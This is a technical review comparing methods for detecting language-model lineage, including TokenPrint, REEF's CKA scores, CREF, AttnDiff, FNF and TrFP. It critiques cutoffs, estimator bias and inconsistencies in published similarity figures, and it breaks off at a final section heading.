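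Having far fewer inputs than dimensions is enough to explain the high untrained score for Cárdenas Piepereit's pair. The test used 24 pairs of words, so at most 48 inputs, against hidden states of 896 and 768 dimensions. Two sets of independent random numbers of those sizes would score about 0.94, more than the observed 0.81. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the near-zero trained score to a few dimensions with very large values, which dominate CKA but have much less influence on a ranking of neighbours.

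Estimator bias alone can't explain the similarity of 0.864 between Usama and Chang's untrained models. If their true similarity were 0.46, as in Tang and colleagues' measurement, a floor of about 0.75 would be needed to raise it to 0.864. With 800 inputs, that floor requires about 2,400 effective dimensions, but the smallest models in the set have only 1,500 to 2,000 dimensions in total. Neighbour overlap, whose chance level here is below 0.01, also ranked the untrained models as more similar. Usama and Chang say that centring the activations and checking with neighbour overlap reduce the concern about bias. The neighbour check does, but centring doesn't, because ordinary CKA already includes it.

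The choice of layers alone could reverse the ranking of trained and untrained models. Usama and Chang report an average CKA of 0.944 for trained models in the middle layers, but 0.274 in the layers after a model's answer appears settled. The trained average of 0.612 must include both high-scoring and low-scoring layers, and if they had compared only the middle ones, the trained models would have scored above the untrained figure of 0.864. Usama and Chang don't say which layers went into either average. The 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.917 they give for deep layers, unless the two figures come from different sets of layers.

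The inputs may matter as much. A random network does not represent meaning, but it preserves some surface features of a text, such as its length and which words it contains. Two random networks can both represent two questions as similar because the questions share many words. Usama and Chang mixed mathematics problems, science questions and sentence completions, which differ greatly in length and wording, so their untrained models could reflect many of the same surface differences. Tang and colleagues' questions all came from one benchmark. Cárdenas Piepereit used single concepts chosen to have little spelling in common, and found very low neighbour overlap between untrained models.

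This account fits all the results, but nobody has tested it by running the same inputs through both groups of models and comparing them layer by layer with a debiased score. Until someone does, it is unclear whether training generally raises or lowers similarity. Some similarity needs no training, since even Tang and colleagues' corrected score for random networks was far above 0.

The random-weights experiment is also a limited test of architecture because it measures only how an architecture processes text before training. Architecture might matter mainly by influencing what a model learns, and testing that requires comparing different architectures trained on the same data.

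### Shared data without shared weights

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, made that comparison while studying a fingerprint based on the words a model is inclined to say next. They wrote 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", in 13 subject areas that included code, history and Chinese-language knowledge. They fixed the list before comparing any models. The test then works like this:

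1. Give the model a prompt and take the last token's hidden state near the end of the network, two layers short of the final one.
2. Pass that hidden state through the model's own output layer, which gives a score for every token as if the model had to answer at that point.
3. Keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens and convert them to plain text, so that models with different tokenizers are comparable.
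4. For two models, divide the number of strings on both lists by the number on at least one list, and average this over all the prompts.

If two lists of 20 share 13 strings, the score is 13 / 27 = 0.48. If they share seven, it is 7 / 33 = 0.21.

Some overlap has nothing to do with the prompt, because common words appear on many lists. Wu and colleagues estimate this overlap by comparing one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt, using 200 random mismatches per pair of models. They subtract this estimate from the overlap on matching prompts to get an excess score. The mismatched lists overlapped by 0.089 on average when the models shared a tokenizer and by 0.054 when they did not.

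They scored 32 open-weight models whose relationships the developers had documented.

| Relationship | Raw score | Excess score | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data but no weights in common | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model and its known base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes from one model family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
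| No known link | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

Models that shared data but no weights scored higher than models that shared weights. If it holds, this result would seriously undermine a test that treats a high score as evidence of inheritance, but the top two rows contain only three pairs each. The pairs in the top row all come from three Pythia models, with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, that were trained on the same text in the same order. Wu and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals of about ±0.013 by resampling the prompts, so the intervals don't reflect how much the result might change with other models.

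The fine-tuned row is also unusual because all three of its pairs match a DeepSeek-R1 distillation with its base. DeepSeek made these models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of R1, its own reasoning model, which changed them a great deal. The pairs scored about 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. An ordinary instruction-tuned version stays much closer to its base, at 0.81 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.76 for Qwen2.5-7B. Shared data can therefore produce scores similar to those of a heavily modified descendant, but in these tests it never produced scores similar to those of a lightly modified one. After the correction for common words, the top two rows are also nearly tied, at 0.35 and 0.33.

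### The same corpus in different hands

The Pythia models share a tokenizer, a training recipe and data, so their similarity could come from any of these. Wu and colleagues therefore added models that other teams had trained on the Pile, the public text collection used to train Pythia. They compared these models' final outputs using the excess score.

| Pair | What differs from Pythia | Pairs | Excess score |
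|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Pythia | Size only | 3 | 0.43 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia | Separate project, same organisation | 3 | 0.43 |
| RWKV-4-Pile and Pythia | Architecture (not a Transformer) | 6 | 0.43 |
| Cerebras-GPT and Pythia | Organisation, tokenizer and recipe | 12 | 0.35 |
| No documented relationship | | 6 | 0.15 |

RWKV is a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Trained on the same data as Pythia, it matched the Pythia models as well as they matched each other, so on this measure the change in architecture made no visible difference. This is better evidence about architecture than the random-weights experiments provide, because both models were fully trained.

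The tokenizer's effect is unclear. Wu and colleagues describe RWKV's tokenizer as different from Pythia's in one passage, but elsewhere they group the two among the same-tokenizer comparisons. Cerebras-GPT does have a different tokenizer from Pythia's, and its score was lower. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to words that the two tokenizers split differently, which would count as disagreements even when the models are producing the same text. Cerebras-GPT's different training recipe could also have contributed.

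The order of the training text made no detectable difference. Pythia was also trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, which changes the order of the text. Pairs of different sizes scored 0.463 when trained on the same stream of tokens and 0.462 when not. Pairs of the same size across the two versions scored higher, at 0.51, but they may have started from the same random seed. Comparing models of different sizes avoids that problem because they can't share starting weights.

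A model's general competence doesn't explain the pattern either. Wu and colleagues followed Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B through their public checkpoints. After 1,000 steps, 0.7% of training, their excess score was already 0.25, although the right answer was among the model's 20 top tokens for only 2% of the 121 prompts with a clear factual answer. The score peaked at 0.43 after 5.6% of training and fell to 0.34 by the end. Similarity to Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 throughout.

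The early agreement probably reflects which words tend to follow which in the Pile, since a model learns such regularities before it learns facts. The later fall suggests that the two models developed their own differences as they improved. However, this trajectory comes from a single pair of models that share a tokenizer and a training recipe as well as data.

The same-corpus comparisons are good evidence that training data can make separately built models alike on this measure, but they concern one corpus. Two companies today will share only some of their web text, and outsiders don't know how much. GPT-2 and OPT, an open model from Meta, are closer to that situation. They share no weights but learned from overlapping web text, and they scored 0.40, about the same as the fine-tuned pairs. Base models from the Qwen and Pythia families scored between 0.14 and 0.18.

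Wu and colleagues add a short formal argument that no refinement of the score can fix this. The score depends only on a model's outputs, so if inheritance and independent training on overlapping text can produce the same outputs, the score is the same in both cases. They therefore recommend using the fingerprint to narrow down candidates and the weights as evidence of how the similarity arose.

### Searching for a parent

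A tester often has a suspect model and a list of candidate parents, and ranks the candidates by their similarity to the suspect. DeepSeek's five R1 distillations make a good test of this method because DeepSeek named the base model of each one. Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidates for each distillation.

| Distillation | Highest-scoring candidate | Second candidate | Rank of true base |
|---|---|---|---|
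| R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) | Qwen2.5-32B (0.57) | 2 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | R1-Qwen-32B (0.47) | Qwen2.5-14B (0.46) | 2 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | R1-Qwen-14B (0.24) | 1 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.26) | 2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) | Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) | 2 |

The method ranked the true base in the top two in all five cases, which is impressive given that it needs only 250 short prompts. For R1-Qwen-7B, it correctly ranked the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B first, where a guess from the tokenizer and the number of parameters would have given the general-purpose version. But that was the only case in which the true base came first, so naming the top candidate as the parent would have been wrong in the other four.

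The wrong answers differed in how they were related to the suspect model. For R1-Qwen-32B and R1-Llama-8B, the top match was an instruction-tuned sibling, which shares weights with the suspect through their common base. For R1-Qwen-14B, it was another R1 distillation, built on a different Qwen base but trained on the same teacher's outputs. For R1-Qwen-1.5B, it was Qwen3-0.6B, which is not an ancestor but a later model from the developer of the suspect's base.

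A fixed cutoff would do no better than the ranking. R1-Qwen-1.5B scored only 0.26 with its true base, and a cutoff low enough to catch that pair would also flag GPT-2 and OPT at 0.40 and the Pythia models at 0.48 as related. Across all 32 models, a pair from the same family outscored a pair from different families about 86% of the time. Using the final output layer raised this to 90%, but many unrelated pairs still scored above related ones.

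The search returns a top candidate even when the parent isn't on the list. When Wu and colleagues removed each true base and reran the ranking, the top candidate was still a relative from the same developer in all five cases. When they also removed the sibling distillations and the instruction-tuned versions of the same base, the margin (the top score divided by the runner-up's) fell below 1.01 in four cases and was 1.09 in the other. They suggest that a small margin may indicate that no close relative is present, though they would want separate data to set a rule. A cutoff would be hard to set from their rankings alone, because with the true base on the list the margin was only about 1.02 for R1-Qwen-32B and about 1.10 for R1-Llama-8B, close to the 1.09 found with every near relative removed.

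## Lineage tests that compare hidden states

TokenPrint uses a hidden state only to find which words a model is likely to produce next, whereas REEF compares the hidden states themselves, using ordinary CKA. Zhang and colleagues presented REEF as a talk at ICLR 2025, and three other teams have since re-run it. On the benchmark preferred in the original paper, one team found that unrelated models score about 0.2, matching the original result, but another found about 0.7. Testers usually treat a score of 0.5 or more as a sign of descent, so the second result would wrongly mark unrelated models as related.

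### Why REEF uses CKA

Zhang and colleagues began with a different test. They joined each TruthfulQA question to a true answer and to a false one, recorded the hidden states of Llama 2-7B at layer 18, and trained a small classifier to tell the true statements from the false. The classifier was right about 80% of the time on Llama 2 and 74–76% of the time on four models fine-tuned from it. On four unrelated models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, it was right 45–51% of the time, no better than guessing.

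A classifier like this ties its weights to specific dimensions of the hidden state, so it would fail on an unrelated model that arranged the statements exactly as Llama 2 does but ordered its dimensions differently. It would also fail on a stolen copy if the thief had reordered the dimensions or pruned some of them. CKA can handle both cases, so Zhang and colleagues switched to it.

Replacing the classifier with CKA discards evidence of lineage. A fine-tuned copy inherits its parent's numbering of the hidden dimensions but an independent model doesn't, so the classifier's success on the four fine-tuned models was good evidence of inheritance. CKA ignores this numbering and compares only how the inputs are arranged relative to one another, which tends to be similar even in unrelated models.

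### The procedure and the original scores

REEF works as follows:

1. Take 200 samples from TruthfulQA.
2. Run them through the source model and the suspect model, and record each model's hidden states at layer 18. The teams that describe their re-runs in detail used the last token of each sample.
3. Compute linear CKA between the two sets of hidden states.
4. Interpret the score. Zhang and colleagues sorted scores into three bands, with boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8, and later teams took 0.5 as the line between unrelated and related models.

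Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2-7B with models derived from it, such as Llama 2-7B-chat and CodeLlama-7B, and with unrelated models, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Baichuan2-7B and Mistral-7B.

| Average CKA with Llama 2-7B | Derived models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Over all pairs of layers | 0.9585 | 0.2361 |
| At layer 18 only | 0.9973 | 0.2223 |

The derived models still scored high after heavy modification. Llemma scored 0.9962, and models with whole blocks of weights removed scored at least 0.93. REEF still identified copies of Llama 2 after Zhang and colleagues had deleted up to 90% of the copies' parameters, although models with that many deletions predicted text very badly.

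The researchers also tried to evade the test by fine-tuning OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, with an extra penalty for resembling the original. When they combined the penalty with ordinary training, the similarity didn't fall. When they used the penalty alone, the model lost the ability to write and repeated the word "and". But the penalty was based on similarity between the models' output scores, not between their hidden states at layer 18, so someone who targeted the hidden states directly might do better.

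All of this concerns the numerator of the likelihood ratio. There was much less evidence for the denominator, and it came mainly from one source model and a few unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't estimate a false-positive rate. Almost any cutoff between 0.24 and 0.96 would have separated the models they tested.

Two of their side experiments already suggested that the gap depends on the set-up. In one, as the number of inputs rose from 10 to 1,000, the derived models' scores stayed near 1.0, while the unrelated models' scores fell and then levelled off below 0.2. Estimation bias produces this kind of fall, and it also means that the unrelated models' true similarity was even lower in that set-up.

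In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced TruthfulQA with other collections of text. The gap between derived and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups used to study toxic language. If derived models score near 1.0 on both, unrelated models must score about 0.5 on ToxiGen, which is at the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues recommended TruthfulQA because it gave the widest gap. That is a reasonable way to choose a probe set, but a gap chosen for being the widest on a few models will usually be narrower on new ones.

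### Same architecture, different data

Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama 2-7B with OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber, which use the Llama architecture but were trained from scratch by other teams on different data. These are better controls than Qwen or Baichuan because differences in architecture can't explain a low similarity. The paper reports low similarities but shows them only as coloured heatmaps, without numerical values. It also reports low similarities between successive generations, comparing Llama 2-7B with Llama 3-8B and InternLM-7B with InternLM2-7B.

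The result supports the claim that a shared architecture alone doesn't produce a high score. It doesn't cover the harder case of two models with the same architecture and data but separate starting weights. Without figures, we also can't tell how far below 0.5 the scores were, and another part of the same paper gives a reason to want those figures.

### What a score of 0.62 with MPT means

FuseLLM-7B combines Llama 2-7B, OpenLLaMA-2-7B and MosaicML's MPT-7B through distribution merging, which trains one model to match the next-token probabilities of several. The cosine similarity between FuseLLM's weights and Llama 2's is 0.9997, while with MPT's it is 0.0000. FuseLLM's weights therefore came from Llama 2, and it inherited at most some behaviour from MPT.

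REEF gave FuseLLM a score of 0.9996 with Llama 2, 0.6713 with OpenLLaMA and 0.6200 with MPT. Zhang and colleagues count all three as correct identifications. But the first and last scores together determine, within narrow limits, what Llama 2 itself must score with MPT:

1. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two models' centred Gram matrices.
2. Angles obey the triangle inequality. If FuseLLM is 2° from one model and 50° from another, those two models must be between 48° and 52° apart.
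3. A cosine of 0.9996 corresponds to an angle of 1.6°, so FuseLLM and Llama 2 are 1.6° apart.
4. A cosine of 0.62 corresponds to 51.7°, so FuseLLM and MPT are 51.7° apart.
5. Llama 2 and MPT are therefore between 50.1° and 53.3° apart, which means a CKA between 0.60 and 0.64.

Llama 2, which was only an ingredient in the merge, would score about the same with MPT as FuseLLM does. Whatever FuseLLM learned from MPT can't have changed the score by more than about 0.02. The other 0.60 is similarity that already existed between Llama 2 and MPT, which different companies trained separately. FuseLLM's score of 0.62 with MPT is therefore no evidence that it inherited anything from MPT.

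The calculation assumes that both scores come from the same inputs and the same layer of FuseLLM. Both scores appear in one table, and Zhang and colleagues report layer 18 for all the experiments in it, which supports this assumption. The choice of MPT layer doesn't matter, because the conclusion concerns whichever MPT hidden states they used.

The same steps put Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA-2-7B between 0.65 and 0.69, which is hard to reconcile with the low similarity between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA-7B in the heatmaps. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two OpenLLaMA models may be different versions, but a reader can't rely on the heatmaps alone.

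The triangle inequality also casts doubt on the scores for a second merged model, FuseChat-7B. It reportedly scores 0.9278 with InternLM2-chat-20B, 0.9701 with Mixtral-8x7B-instruct and 0.9991 with Qwen1.5-chat-72B. If the last two scores are right, Mixtral and Qwen1.5-72B must score at least 0.96 with each other, as high as the pruned descendants of Llama 2 score, although one comes from a French company and the other from a Chinese one. A simpler explanation is a copying error, because the three scores exactly match those for three pruned versions of Llama 2 elsewhere in the same table. These three scores are the basis for Zhang and colleagues' claim that only REEF could identify FuseChat's sources.

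A tester can apply this check to any suspect that is very close to a known model, but the limits widen quickly as their similarity falls. If the suspect scores 0.99 with its source, its score with a third model can differ from the source's by up to 0.14. At 0.95 the difference can reach 0.32, so the tester has to measure the source against the third model directly.

### The same test on other text

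In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) compared Llama 2-7B with seven unrelated models on five collections of text, again using 200 samples and layer 18. The seven ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 Large (2019) to Mistral-7B and InternLM2.5. The collections cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), privacy (ConfAIde), the safety of answers (PKU-SafeRLHF), toxic language (ToxiGen) and the sentiment of film reviews (SST2).

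| Probe text | Lowest score | Highest score | Unrelated models above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0 of 7 |
| ConfAIde | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0 of 7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.43 | 0.52 | 2 of 7 |
| ToxiGen | 0.47 | 0.64 | 6 of 7 |
| SST2 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 7 of 7 |

The TruthfulQA row reproduces the original finding, and the ToxiGen row fits the narrower gap that the original paper reported. But on SST2 the 0.5 cutoff would flag every unrelated model, including GPT-2 Large at 0.60. In all, 15 of the 35 comparisons exceed 0.5.

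The probe text affects the score far more than the choice of unrelated model does. On TruthfulQA, the seven models' scores are within 0.05 of one another despite large differences in size, age and developer. The average score is 0.22 on TruthfulQA and 0.63 on SST2. Zhang, Xu and Zheng point out that an accuser could choose whichever text collection gives the most incriminating score, without changing either model.

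That danger comes from comparing a score on one text with a cutoff from another. Lightly fine-tuned descendants of Llama 2 score close to 1.0, so they could still be easy to distinguish from unrelated models that score 0.63. A tester using SST2 would need a cutoff above 0.7, set by running unrelated models on SST2.

### The same test on newer models

Tang and colleagues re-ran REEF on TruthfulQA with seven newer model families. With ordinary CKA, unrelated pairs averaged 0.718, and all of them scored above the 0.5 cutoff. After debiasing, the average was 0.646.

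The scores of related and unrelated pairs overlapped even after debiasing, so no cutoff could classify every pair correctly. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has the same developer but shares no weights with it.

They then extended the test to 56 models, adding fine-tuned, merged, quantised (stored with lower-precision weights) and distilled versions of each family. Using the 14 base and instruction-tuned models as sources gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Similarity averaged 0.889 for the related pairs and 0.728 for the unrelated pairs. At a cutoff of 0.5, REEF flagged every pair of both kinds, so its true-positive and false-positive rates were both 100%. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and a flag carried no information about lineage. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only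 21 pairings of families, but the result is still clear for these models because REEF flagged all of them.

Tang and colleagues also re-ran REEF on the Llama 2-7B descendants from the original paper. The Sheared-LLaMA models in the table were made by pruning Llama 2-7B to a smaller size, continuing the training, and then tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

| Descendant of Llama 2-7B | Original score | Tang and colleagues' score |
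|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.9947 | 0.9950 |
| Llemma-7B | 0.9962 | 0.9979 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, pruned only | 0.9368 | 0.6742 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 0.9676 | 0.5726 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B with ShareGPT | 0.9710 | 0.4235 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, pruned only | 0.9278 | 0.6310 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 0.9701 | 0.6741 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B with ShareGPT | 0.9991 | 0.9992 |

The fine-tuned models agree almost perfectly, but five of the six pruned models don't. One true descendant scores 0.4235, which is below the 0.5 cutoff and below every unrelated pair in the 14-model test. If these figures are right, REEF loses much of its robustness to pruning, which was one of the main reasons for choosing CKA.

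The last row looks wrong in both columns. If Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B scores 0.6741 with Llama 2 and its ShareGPT version scores 0.9992, then by the triangle inequality Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B and its ShareGPT version can't score more than 0.70 with each other. Tuning on conversations would have had to move the model far from Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B and almost exactly back to Llama 2. A mislabelled file could explain this, but so could something else in how the two teams ran that model.

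### Why TruthfulQA gives 0.2 in one study and 0.7 in another

The original paper and Zhang, Xu and Zheng report a CKA similarity of about 0.22 between unrelated models on TruthfulQA, while Tang and colleagues report about 0.72. All three studies used 200 samples, layer 18 and ordinary CKA, so neither the estimator nor the sample size can explain the difference. The studies compared different models, and they may also have prepared the text and hidden states differently.

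| | Models | Inputs | Token | Rescaling of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original REEF | Llama 2-7B against others | TruthfulQA samples | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Zhang, Xu and Zheng | Llama 2-7B against others | TruthfulQA samples | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Tang and colleagues | Seven newer families | TruthfulQA samples | Last | Unspecified |

Most of Tang and colleagues' models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may simply be more alike, but that can't fully explain the high scores. When Tang and colleagues gave their seven models random weights, debiased CKA still averaged 0.46. That is about twice what the other two studies found for trained models, even though those studies used a measure that inflates scores. Random weights don't belong to any generation, so something in the inputs or the processing must have raised the scores. The FuseLLM calculation is also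 evidence that generation isn't the whole explanation, because it gives 0.60 to 0.64 for Llama 2 and MPT, both from 2023.

Llama 2 and MPT are also the pair with the most directly conflicting published figures. Zhang, Xu and Zheng scored the pair at 0.2111 on TruthfulQA. If that figure were right under the original paper's settings, FuseLLM would have scored between 0.18 and 0.24 with MPT, not 0.62. Either the two numbers came from different settings or one of them is wrong.

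**Rescaling.** Some researchers standardise hidden states before computing CKA, dividing each dimension by its standard deviation so that all dimensions count equally. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) did this when they re-ran REEF in *Beyond QA Matching*, and they describe it as REEF's own convention. A small example shows how much it can matter. Suppose two models have two hidden dimensions each, and the probe set has four inputs.

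| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10, 10, −10, −10 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Model B | 10, −10, −10, 10 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

The models agree perfectly on the second dimension and not at all on the first, which is ten times larger. The first dimension dominates the Gram matrices, so CKA is 0.0001. Standardising gives both dimensions the same weight and raises CKA to 0.5. It can also lower CKA. If the models agreed perfectly on the first dimension and not at all on the second, standardising would reduce CKA from 0.9999 to 0.5.

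Real hidden states often have a few very large dimensions, so standardising could raise or lower a score substantially. This matters because Tang and colleagues' scores were higher than the original ones for unrelated models and lower for pruned descendants. Anything that only inflated CKA would have raised both.

**Input format.** The classifier experiment in the original paper used questions joined to answers, and Zeng and colleagues used the first 200 statements in a TruthfulQA file. A tester could also use the questions alone. Their last token is nearly always a question mark, so its hidden state varies only with the preceding text. Statements end in different words, and two models may group inputs with similar endings together even if their hidden states have little else in common. Several statements may also share a question, which would produce the same obvious clusters in both models.

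The published figures don't isolate this effect, but Zhang, Xu and Zheng's results suggest how large it could be. When they changed only the text, the average score for the same seven models rose from 0.22 to 0.63. That increase is about four fifths of the difference between the two TruthfulQA figures.

Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the set-up, and either rescaling or input format could account for that part. It is unclear from the published descriptions which one did, or how much the newer models contributed. Running Llama 2, MPT, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B through one program and changing one setting at a time would test this directly. Llama 2 and MPT would be the best pair to start with, since the existing figures for them differ by a factor of three.

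Until then, the same REEF score can mean different things in different laboratories. A score of 0.72 would be far above every unrelated model in Zhang, Xu and Zheng's TruthfulQA comparison, but ordinary for an unrelated pair in Tang and colleagues'. There is stronger evidence that 0.5 is not a safe cutoff. Unrelated models exceeded it in two independent re-tests, one that changed the text and one that changed the models. The original paper's scores for FuseLLM imply that Llama 2 and MPT exceed it too.

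### REEF as a ranking method

Even with a bad cutoff, a score can still be useful, because related pairs can score higher than unrelated ones on average. Zhang, Xu and Zheng tested this on LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven base models, and report an AUC of 0.878 for REEF. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

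They also raised the cutoff until only 1% of unrelated pairs passed it, and REEF then recognised 62.7% of the related pairs. The likelihood ratio at that cutoff is 0.627 / 0.01, or about 63, compared with 1 for the 0.5 cutoff on Tang and colleagues' models. However, at the higher cutoff REEF misses more than a third of true descendants.

REEF's accuracy on LeafBench is 89.4%, which may be only slightly better than always answering "unrelated". If the benchmark compares each model with all seven bases, six in seven pairs are unrelated, and that answer would be right about 86% of the time.

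Zeng and colleagues used REEF to find a model's parent instead of judging a single pair of models. They collected 34 models, including 22 whose direct parent is publicly documented, and ranked up to 19 candidate parents for each of the 22. Their version of REEF compared standardised hidden states from the last token at layer index 18.

REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 of the 22 cases and among the top three in 21. Guessing would rank it first in about one. REEF's AUC for distinguishing true parents from candidates in other families was 0.968, so those candidates rarely outscored the true parent. Most of the seven wrong answers were therefore probably siblings or other relatives of the suspect, and the list contained many of these.

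This is the most favourable of the three re-tests, partly because the task was easier. Sixteen of the 22 cases were instruction tuning or quantisation, which leave a model close to its parent. Ranking also avoids the shifting baseline, because if the probe text makes every unrelated candidate score 0.7, the parent can still come first with 0.85.

All three re-tests come from papers that propose a rival method and use REEF as a baseline, and Hanzhou Wu is an author of two of them. They may therefore overstate REEF's failures, particularly on pruned models, where a small difference in set-up could have hurt its results. This is less of a concern for the problems with the 0.5 cutoff, because unrelated models had already reached 0.5 on ToxiGen in the original paper.

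## Methods designed to separate inheritance from convergence

REEF fails on newer models because separately trained models arrange the same texts in similar ways. A better test would compare a feature that survives fine-tuning and pruning but that independent training doesn't reproduce. Four recent methods try different features. CREF uses a model's responses to particular concepts, AttnDiff uses the shift in attention when one word of a prompt changes, FNF uses groups of neurons that are active together, and TrFP uses how much each layer changes the hidden state.

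Tang and colleagues, who proposed TrFP, explain why such a property might exist. The hidden state at layer 18 is the starting state plus the updates from earlier layers, and different sequences of updates can add up to similar results. Each update depends on its layer's weights, so two unrelated models may arrange texts similarly through different updates. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, and therefore with the same sequence of updates.

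This argument shows only that routes can differ. Two models trained on the same text with the same recipe might still learn to process it in the same order. The evidence for each method therefore depends on which unrelated models its developers tested.

All four methods ignore the numbering of neurons, as CKA does, so they also give up the evidence from matching positions.

### CREF: responses along concept directions

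CREF (concept response fingerprints) finds directions in the hidden space that correspond to concepts and measures how far each input's hidden state lies along them. A common way to find such a direction is to average the hidden states of texts that express a concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. Tang and colleagues use ten concepts with 200 samples each and compare two models' responses with linear CKA.

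The fingerprint takes up 0.0076 MiB for every model, enough to store one number at standard precision for each of 2,000 samples. REEF needs about 3 MiB for Llama 2-7B.

CREF's weakness as a lineage test is that it relies on concepts, which are what unrelated models are most likely to share. By keeping only the responses to concepts, it may discard the details that differ between models.

### AttnDiff: changes in attention

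Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, a different team from REEF's, compare how a model redistributes its attention when the meaning of a prompt reverses. The method works as follows:

1. Write 60 prompts, ten each on code, mathematics, economics, medicine, everyday questions and safety. Make a second version of each by changing one word, for example replacing "never" with "always" in a sentence about whether parallel lines intersect.
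2. Run both versions through the model and record every head's attention matrix. If the tokenizer splits the two versions into different numbers of tokens, average neighbouring entries until the matrices are the same size.
3. Subtract the original matrix from the altered one.
4. Keep the three largest singular values of the difference, which measure the strength of its main patterns.
5. Join these numbers across all heads and layers into one row per prompt pair. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each row contains 3,072 numbers.
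6. Compare the two models' tables of 60 rows using ordinary linear CKA.

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, such as a head's tendency to put most of its weight on the first token. When the team tested the original attention matrices without subtracting, eight unrelated models had an average score of 0.37 with Llama 2-7B, and Llemma, a true descendant, scored only 0.29. With subtraction, the unrelated average fell to 0.1647 and Llemma's score rose to 0.99.

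Zeng and colleagues apply a similar idea to outputs, measuring how small changes to a question alter the probabilities a model gives to four possible answers. They report that models from the same family are still hard to tell apart.

### FNF: neurons that are active together

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, borrow a technique from brain imaging, where researchers look for regions that are active at the same time. Their functional network fingerprint has five steps:

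1. Run ten Wikipedia passages through each model and record the output of one Transformer layer for every token.
2. In each model separately, use independent component analysis, which splits mixed signals into independent sources, to find 64 groups of hidden dimensions that rise and fall together.
3. For each group, average the activity of its main neurons at each token. This gives a curve that runs along the passage.
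4. Compute the rank correlation between every curve in one model and every curve in the other, and average it over the ten passages. Rank correlation depends on when two curves are high or low, not on how high or low they are.
5. Take the highest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 averages as the score.

Taking the highest value raises the score of unrelated models, but a rough calculation suggests the effect is small. For random curves, the average correlation over ten 300-token passages would have a standard deviation of about 0.018, and the highest of 4,096 such averages would be about 0.07. Neighbouring tokens have similar activity, so the real chance level is higher. Even so, unrelated models in the study score between 0.17 and 0.38, which probably reflects something they share.

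The score also depends on a single pair of groups. If both models have a group that responds to punctuation, they may score well even if their other 63 groups have nothing in common. Different tokenizers could instead lower the score for reasons unrelated to the weights, because the curves have to line up token by token. The formula requires both models to split a passage into the same number of tokens, and the paper doesn't explain how to align the curves when they don't.

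### TrFP: how much each layer changes the hidden state

TrFP, short for trajectory fingerprinting, follows the hidden state of a text's last token through the network. Let *h*₀ be the state before the first layer and *h*ₗ the state after *l* layers. Double bars stand for the length of a vector. Tang and colleagues compute three descriptors for each text at each layer:

- Relative update: ρₗ = ‖*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ‖ / ‖*h*ₗ‖, the size of the layer's change relative to the state it received.
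- Change in relative update: δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁, which is set to 0 at the first layer.
- Net distance: *e*ₗ = ‖*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*₀‖, the distance between the current state and the starting state.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and starts at (3, 4), which has length 5. The first layer adds (3, −4), also of length 5, so ρ is 5/5 = 1 and the net distance is 5. The state is now (6, 0), which has length 6. The second layer adds (0, 3), so ρ is 3/6 = 0.5 and δ is −0.5. The state is now (6, 3), and the net distance has fallen to 3.16 because the second update partly cancelled the first.

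To compare two models, the tester does the following:

1. Compute the three descriptors for 200 texts at every layer.
2. At each layer, subtract each descriptor's average over the 200 texts. Then divide by that descriptor's standard deviation over all layers and texts.
3. Match layers by relative depth, so that the middle layer of a 32-layer model corresponds to the middle layer of a 48-layer one.
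4. For each text and each matched layer, take the cosine similarity between the two models' lists of three descriptors. The average of these cosines is the score.

The subtraction in step 2 removes the pattern that a layer follows on every text. For example, if the early layers of most Transformers make large updates, that no longer counts as a resemblance. The score depends on which texts cause a layer to make an unusually large or small update. Cosines can be negative, so two models with unrelated patterns should score about 0.

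### Six methods on the same models

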